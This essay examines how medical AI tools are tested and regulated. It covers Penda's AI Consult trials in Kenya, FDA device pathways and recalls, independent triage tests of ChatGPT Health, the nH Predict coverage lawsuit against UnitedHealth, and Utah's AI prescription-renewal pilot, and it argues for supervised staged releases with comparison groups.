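Clinicians also ignored many red alerts. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the shadow group, where nobody could see the alerts. After Penda coached its clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues, the rate fell to 20%, while the shadow group's stayed at 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which chance could explain, and reached 13% afterwards.

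This is iterative deployment done well, with a comparison group throughout. However, the reviewers saw only the clinicians' notes, and a clinician can clear a red alert by writing a better note without giving better care. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could have been due to chance, and only about 38% of patients had answered. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

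### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a larger team began a trial of the tool's effect on patients. The team enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). These patients gave written consent. In the earlier study, Penda's general consent form had covered follow-up calls and the use of patients' records, and the ethics committee had not required separate consent.

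Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one supplying 23% of the AI group but 9% of the comparison group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one.

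The trial was too small to settle the matter. Suppose the tool really cuts failures from 2% to 1.5%. A trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. With 94 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the number needed grows by a factor of

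1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93

to more than 20,000 in each group. The trial had fewer than 5,000.

Experts judged that the tool improved clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts considered the decision whether to follow it unjustified in 72%. Letting clinicians overrule the tool can protect patients from bad advice, but here it also meant that much good advice went unused.

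Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial could not detect rare harms, which they say would take more than 100,000 patients to detect. The trial also included less coaching than the earlier study, in which the benefit grew after Penda pressed clinicians to act on alerts. Although their headlines differ, both studies found better notes, and neither established that patients recovered more often.

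### American device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, where the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers usually do this with technical tests or past records, not a trial on patients. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and later products can claim equivalence to it. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence that they are safe and effective.

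Showing that a new program is equivalent to an existing one does not show that it helps patients. If one program finds 90% of strokes in an archive of brain scans and a rival finds 89%, the FDA may clear the rival even though neither company has shown that patients recover better. This is reasonable when a radiologist also reads every scan, but less so when the program decides which scans the radiologist reads first.

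In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes to a medical device along with the device itself, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. A plan might let a company retrain its stroke-detection software for a new brand of scanner if the retrained version still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. This makes iteration faster while still requiring the company to set the standard before it sees the results. It helps less with unexpected faults, because a correction outside the plan may need a new review.

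A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This could mean that companies found faults quickly or had tested too little beforehand. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market without reported clinical validation, which favours the second explanation. A recall can be just a software correction, so the count does not measure injuries.

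Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but they have no general duty to measure an AI device's accuracy at every hospital that uses it. A regular local audit would find missed strokes that nobody thinks to report. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use.

A 2016 law exempts certain software from these rules if it advises clinicians and they can independently review the reasons for its advice. The exemption makes sense only if clinicians have the time and inclination to do that review, and the response to Penda's red alerts gives some reason to doubt that they do.

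### Consumer health chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and ask for advice, and no clinician checks the answer. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that around 40 million American adults use it for health advice each day. OpenAI says the product is not meant for diagnosis or treatment, which helps keep it outside the rules for medical devices.

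The first independent safety test appeared on 23 February, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai wrote 60 medical cases, presented each in 16 variations and compared the 960 answers with the judgement of three doctors. The chatbot did well on cases of moderate urgency. But according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, sometimes advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. It also gave warnings about suicide inconsistently, a serious fault because many people in crisis already talk to chatbots.

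If the rates held for 1,000 real users, 20 with an emergency and 500 with nothing urgent, the chatbot would underestimate about 10 of the emergencies and send about 325 people to a doctor sooner than necessary. The rates may not hold, because clinicians wrote the cases and real users can add details or ask again. The test also had no comparison group of people using a search engine or a telephone advice line.

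Andrew Bean and colleagues included a comparison group in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and let some consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the rest used whatever they normally would. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they were given the full description and worked alone. People using the models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than the comparison group. Some users left out important facts, and others missed the right answer among several suggestions. Newer models may ask better questions, but testing a model alone would not show whether people answer them.

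In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji therefore regards real-world triage as the decisive test. However, triage performance is hard to judge from ordinary use, because OpenAI sees the conversation but seldom what happens afterwards. Someone who stays at home with a heart attack on a chatbot's advice may die before they can report the error. Ramaswamy and colleagues found their result within weeks of the launch, using written cases and no patients, so OpenAI could have run the same test before the launch.

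### Insurance and nH Predict

People can ignore a chatbot's advice, but patients may not know that their insurer uses an algorithm. UnitedHealth Group's nH Predict tool estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company, alleging that it used the tool to override doctors and cut off care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum replied that the tool is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the patient's plan, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

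The news site STAT reported that managers had set employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's prediction (InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises the claim). If so, the predictions would have shaped the stays that appeared to confirm them. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days for a woman who needs 25. The insurer stops paying on day 17, she goes home because she cannot afford to stay, and the record shows a 17-day stay. A developer who compares predictions with actual stays will find the tool very accurate, just as police find crime where predictive software sends them. To detect the error, the developer would also need records of what happened afterwards, such as falls, readmissions and deaths.

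The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that they won more than 90% of their appeals. As with welfare appeals, these figures cannot show how many denials were wrong, but independent doctors could estimate this by reviewing a random sample of denials.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let some of the claims proceed. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested (Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers asked to replace William Hull, one of the patients suing, with the executors of his estate. By 17 August the two sides were arguing over a new defence the company wanted to add, and the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them sue on behalf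 of all affected patients (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Nearly three years after the suit began, no court had decided whether the tool wrongly ended anyone's care.

An insurer could easily test such a tool in shadow mode. The insurer would follow the patients whom the tool would have sent home earlier than their doctors did, and learn whether those patients needed the extra days.

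### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing how far a state can remove the clinician from a medical decision. Its agreement with the company Doctronic lets an AI system renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. State and federal law would not normally allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system covers 191 common drugs, excluding injectables and controlled substances, and cannot start a new treatment or change an existing one.

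The pilot has three phases. According to Healthesystems, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first limit as 250 prescriptions per drug class, which is much stricter. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase and random samples in the third. If 2% of renewals were unsafe, a sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of including none of them, while a review of all 1,000 would almost certainly find several.

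After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations. A second physician reviewed the other 9%, and overall at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Neither physician would have approved the remaining 3% on the information available. The 97% figure is also generous, because only renewals that the first physician had not approved got a second opinion. Physicians thought that 31% of the cases the AI referred to them did not need their attention.

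The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the AI had gathered, so they might not notice a question it had failed to ask. The state has begun an independent review, and in May its AI office examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)). The early results include no comparison with patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way, and those patients may also get the wrong drug or go without.

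In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, noting that physicians still reviewed every renewal, and later set up a joint working group with the board. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, which suggests that the state has not treated the move to less supervision as automatic.

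The conditions for stopping Utah's pilot are less clear. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that companies in the state's programme face "clear termination triggers". In its public account of the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it may require changes if the risks it observes warrant them, but it gives no error rate that would end the pilot or return it to full review. Doctronic reports monthly, and no serious safety incident had come to light in the first three months. A published limit, such as a return to full review if more than 1% of sampled renewals prove unsafe, would let the licensing board and the public check whether the state keeps to it.

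Utah's AI prescribing pilot does better on consent and on letting patients opt out. Patients choose whether to use the system, which charges $4 for a renewal, and they can still ask their own doctor. But Michelle Mello of Stanford University warns that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, and that vendors may later change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

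### When waiting costs lives

Doctronic's Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they do not take their medicines, and that about 30% of the problem, which would be 37,500 deaths, comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. His company has a commercial interest in that estimate, and easier renewals would prevent only some of the deaths, since some people cannot afford the drug. But preventing even 1% of them would save 375 people a year, so a long delay could do more harm than a careful pilot.

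Medicine has often been slow to act on evidence. By the early 1970s, trials had given good grounds for thinking that clot-dissolving drugs save lives after a heart attack, as researchers later showed by combining the results. But most experts did not routinely recommend the drugs until the late 1980s. Much of the delay came after the trials, because nobody had yet combined their results.

Trials can also be quick. In March 2020 British researchers began testing treatments for Covid-19 in ordinary hospitals. They kept procedures simple and took outcomes largely from routine records. By June they knew that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators from about 41% to 29%. Doctors elsewhere who gave unproven drugs to everyone, understandably wanting to help, treated many more patients but learned much less.

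Penda could do something similar. It has about 400,000 visits a year, so a comparison built into ordinary care could in principle cover 100,000 visits in three months. The trial enrolled fewer than 10,000 patients in twelve weeks, partly because staff had to get written consent and follow up with each patient. Its best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which would mean 2,000 fewer a year across the network, but the uncertainty ranges from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. Given these numbers, it seems wrong either to withhold the tool from everyone until a perfect trial is finished or to give it to everyone and end the comparison.

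A supervised staged release is a good response to the argument from delay when three conditions hold: ordinary care is poor or scarce, a clinician can stop a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient, and the important harms appear during follow-up. AI Consult largely meets these conditions, although rare harms may not appear during follow-up. A sepsis alert meets them if the hospital has enough staff to handle the false alarms. Utah's pilot meets them only while physicians review renewals before they are issued, since a later review may come after the patient has taken the wrong drug.

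ChatGPT Health has no clinician in that position, but OpenAI could still have created a comparison group. It opened the service with a waiting list, so it could have admitted people in random order and, with their consent, asked everyone a month later whether they had needed emergency care and how soon they got it. The people still waiting would have lost nothing they already had.

The argument that testing delays treatment hardly applies to nH Predict. A patient whose doctor already decides how long she stays loses no treatment while her insurer tests its software, and if the test takes another year, the insurer bears the cost.
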